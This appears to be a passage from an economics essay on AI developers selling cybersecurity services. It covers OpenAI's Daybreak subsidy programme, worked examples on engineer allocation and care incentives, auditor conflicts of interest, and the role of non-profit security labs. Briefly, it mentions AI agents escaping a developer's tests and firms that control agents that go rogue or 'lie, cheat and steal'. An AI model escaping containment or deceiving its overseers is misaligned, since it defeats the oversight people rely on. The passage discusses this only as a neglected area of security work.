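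As aid, this money could be very useful to a small water utility, which would gain little from a general business discount. Mboizi (2026) stresses in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* that the money is mainly for organisations with few resources. Short-term help also makes sense if most of the work is a single clean-up of old code.

The programme could also build a market. Its value depends on what OpenAI would otherwise charge, and it may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion to provide. Suppose all the money goes on access and OpenAI's computing costs are 40 cents for every dollar of its usual price, so the programme costs $400 million. Participants would be using $2 billion worth of Daybreak a year at the usual price. If a fifth of this use continued at full price after the subsidy ended, OpenAI would collect $400 million a year and keep $240 million after computing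 costs, enough to recover the cost of the programme in about 20 months.

Those numbers are invented, and many water utilities may never be able to pay the full price. But a utility should ask what Daybreak will cost in the seventh month and whether its staff could switch to another company's model.

### Where should an engineer work?

Suppose a developer can have a security engineer work either inside the company or for a client for a year. Inside the company, the engineer would prevent $2 million of expected loss. The developer bears 30% of that loss, so it would save $0.6 million. The client work would earn it $1 million. The salary is the same either way, so the developer sells the engineer's time.

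If the client gains only what it pays, the engineer's year is worth $1 million to society instead of $2 million. The developer is $0.4 million better off, while outsiders lose $1.4 million of protection.

More generally, this developer would sell a year of any engineer's time if that engineer would prevent less than about $3.3 million of losses inside the company, because 30% of $3.3 million is about $1 million. Selling is better for society only if the engineer would prevent less than $1 million. So a team can look very successful because it sells work the company should have kept.

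Several changes to the example would make the developer's choice a good one. In every row of this table, the developer earns $1 million from selling, and the values are in millions of dollars:

| Change to the example | Inside work saves the developer | Inside work saves society | Client work is worth to society | Developer's choice | Best for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Sell | No |
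| The developer bears 60% of the loss | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Keep | Yes |
| A break-in would also drive away buyers | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Keep | Yes |
| The client's work prevents $3 million of loss | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Sell | Yes |
| Inside work prevents only $0.8 million | 0.24 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Sell | Yes |

The row on lost buyers is based on the assumptions that a serious break-in would cost the developer $700 million in profit from future sales, and that a year of inside work reduces the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. That adds $0.7 million to the developer's savings. Client work could plausibly prevent $3 million in losses when the client is a hospital or a water utility, because its patients or residents benefit too.

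What the team learns from client work could also make up for the loss. If one engineer in a team of ten works for clients, the other nine would have to become about 5.6% more effective at protecting the developer to replace the missing $1 million of protection. That seems possible if the clients face the same attackers as the developer. But Semafor reports that many businesses fear AI labs want to compete with their own customers, and that the labs have promised not to. The more strictly a developer keeps clients' information from its other teams, the less those teams can learn from it.

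The developer would not have to choose if it could hire another engineer. If each engineer cost $0.5 million a year, it would hire one for the client and one for inside work, since each would bring in or save more than that. But salaries will rise if every AI company is also looking for engineers to send to clients. At $0.7 million, only the client work would still be profitable.

Forrester considers the shortage of engineers who can install AI systems at clients the main limit on how fast companies adopt Daybreak. OpenAI's deployment company had only about 150 such engineers. The partner network eases this shortage because Accenture's staff can do much of the work. If one OpenAI engineer can support ten client projects a year, and each is worth $1 million to the client and costs the partner $700,000, society gains $3 million, more than the $2 million from inside work. On these assumptions,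 selling through partners is much easier to defend than ordinary consulting.

### Profiting from the threat

In *Anthropic Promises to Send the Market for Anti-Virus Software Booming*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) compares AI security to antivirus software, which nobody needed before the internet. He suspects that much of the future demand for AI companies' services may come from defence against attacks that their own models make possible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that the capabilities that help defenders can also help attackers. The August letter urged every organisation to raise its security standards immediately. This may be good advice, but OpenAI, which published the letter, also sells a product for raising those standards.

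The worked example shows how this could reduce care. A firm that bears 30% of a loss of 1,000 (in millions of dollars) spends 11.0 on care. Now suppose potential victims buy protection from the same firm, which makes a profit of 10 cents on every dollar of expected loss. When care makes its model less dangerous, the firm sells less protection. It therefore minimises

c + 30·e^(−c/10) − 10·e^(−c/10) = c + 20·e^(−c/10)

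The firm spends 10·ln 2 ≈ 6.9, and the expected loss rises from 33.3 to 50.0. With a profit of 20 cents on the dollar, it would spend nothing. The calculation leaves out the attacks that the protection stops, and stopping them could make up for some or all of the difference.

The problem disappears if demand for protection does not depend on how well a developer safeguards its own models. This is fairly likely when hackers can choose among many models, because one developer's safeguards will hardly change how many attacks a bank expects. It is less likely for the developer with the best model, at least until rivals catch up.

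There is good evidence that developers did not invent the threat to make sales. In October 2026, a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, forced some sites offline while their owners repaired them. A researcher found the flaw with an OpenAI model, and the security firm Wiz found it separately. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) conclude in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that the danger is real, though different from what people had imagined. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. He writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company is starting to train models to write extremely secure code, and that mathematical proofs could show that important software is free of certain flaws. If this works, it will also shrink the market for finding flaws, which is some evidence that OpenAI is not trying to prolong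 the threat.

Selling special access may encourage developers to adopt stricter safeguards. If the ordinary model refuses to write attacks, honest security experts have a reason to apply for the vetted version and pay for it. The developer then earns money from a safeguard that would otherwise only annoy customers. But a small security firm that can't get approval is worse off.

### Work that clients do not buy

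A security team that depends on clients will tend to do what they ask for. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer rewards a task it can measure, employees may neglect one it can't. A security team rewarded for revenue may therefore neglect preventing thefts, because its employer can easily measure revenue but not the number of thefts the team prevented.

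Chaver thinks few people outside the AI safety community are likely to work on containing rogue AI. A bank will pay to find flaws in its payment system, but it has little reason to pay to stop OpenAI's agents from escaping OpenAI's tests. If managers judge a security team by its sales, the people working on containment may look unprofitable and become easier to cut.

Staff, like money, can move from internal security to the products a company sells. Matt Knight, who used to run security inside OpenAI, is now its vice-president for security products, according to Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*. One such move doesn't prove a pattern, and Knight's experience may make the products better. A company could reduce the risk of such shifts by giving internal security its own budget and staff, which the sales team can't borrow. It could also promise a share of its security revenue to internal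 work, but this money, like the lump-sum grant discussed earlier, might replace what the company already spends.

### Who checks the reports?

Flaws are now easy to find, but somebody still has to check and repair them. Anthropic offers open-source projects a free scanner that produces reports without a person checking them first. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns that some reports may be wrong, so maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to work out which ones matter. Checking 200 reports at two hours each would take one person ten weeks of full-time work. In January 2026, the free software project curl stopped paying cash rewards for bug reports, partly because people had sent in so many worthless AI-written reports.

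Accurate reports create work too. If each of Anthropic's 129,000 verified vulnerabilities took four hours to repair, the repairs would take about 260 people working full time for a year.

Maintainers are still better off knowing about a serious flaw before criminals do, and AI can write repairs as well as reports. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* concedes that a "vulnerability report does not protect an organization." OpenAI includes open-source maintainers in its $1 billion programme and wants Daybreak to help them test fixes. A fair rule would require a company that scans a project uninvited to check its reports first and offer a tested repair with each one. If checking a report costs the company $100, it will probably send fewer useless ones.

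### What happened when auditors sold consulting

Auditors have faced a similar conflict. They check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays them and may also buy their advice. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon did too. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

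Researchers have disagreed about how much harm the consulting did. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002) that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their profits. Hollis Ashbaugh and colleagues found weaker evidence of this in 2003, when they measured manipulation differently. Mark DeFond and colleagues found in 2002 that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn investors that a client might fail.

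The hope of future sales may influence auditors more than current fees do. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014), Monika Causholli and colleagues found signs that before the 2002 law, some auditors were more lenient with clients that went on to buy more consulting from them. Overall, the evidence suggests that consulting didn't ruin most audits but did tempt auditors to be lenient when they had a lot to sell.

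For AI, this is an argument for having someone other than the seller judge security, rather than for banning developers from selling it. A consultancy that earns a lot from services built on OpenAI's models would be a poor choice to audit OpenAI's own security. A developer also has a conflict of interest if its model writes a client's code and then checks it for flaws. Forrester recommends keeping other companies' security tools partly so that "the code writer is not the code checker". Mboizi advises buyers to plan how they will independently verify Daybreak's findings and repairs.

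### Independent firms and non-profits

Companies that do not train large models can sell protection without adding to the threat. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* describes a new group of firms that defend against hackers, repair unreliable agents and control those that go rogue. These firms can criticise a developer's model more freely because they have no sales of it to lose. But many rely on developers for access to the strongest models, and might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result if they could lose that access. They also have to sell what customers will buy, so they may drift towards the same profitable work.

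Chaver compares three kinds of organisation outside the labs. Start-ups such as Irregular develop security technology and sell it widely. Consultancies such as Amodo Design build prototypes to a client's specification, which can show policymakers what is possible before anybody sells it. Non-profit laboratories can develop technology and give it away. Chaver's model is the organisation behind Lean, a free program for checking mathematical proofs.

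A non-profit doesn't need a customer for each project, so it can spend years on protection that customers won't yet pay for, such as defending model weights against the most capable states. But it needs donors or public funders, who may lose interest. It may also build something that no developer will install. Chaver thinks that success outside the labs depends heavily on how easily the labs can adopt the result. The labs' own security teams don't have this problem, but they spend most of their time on urgent, short-term work.

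A developer could pay a non-profit or a consultancy to do some of the long-term work, while its own engineers make sure the result fits its systems. In the example, the developer would still pay no more than $0.6 million for $2 million of protection. If the work cost $1 million, somebody else would have to pay the other $0.4 million.
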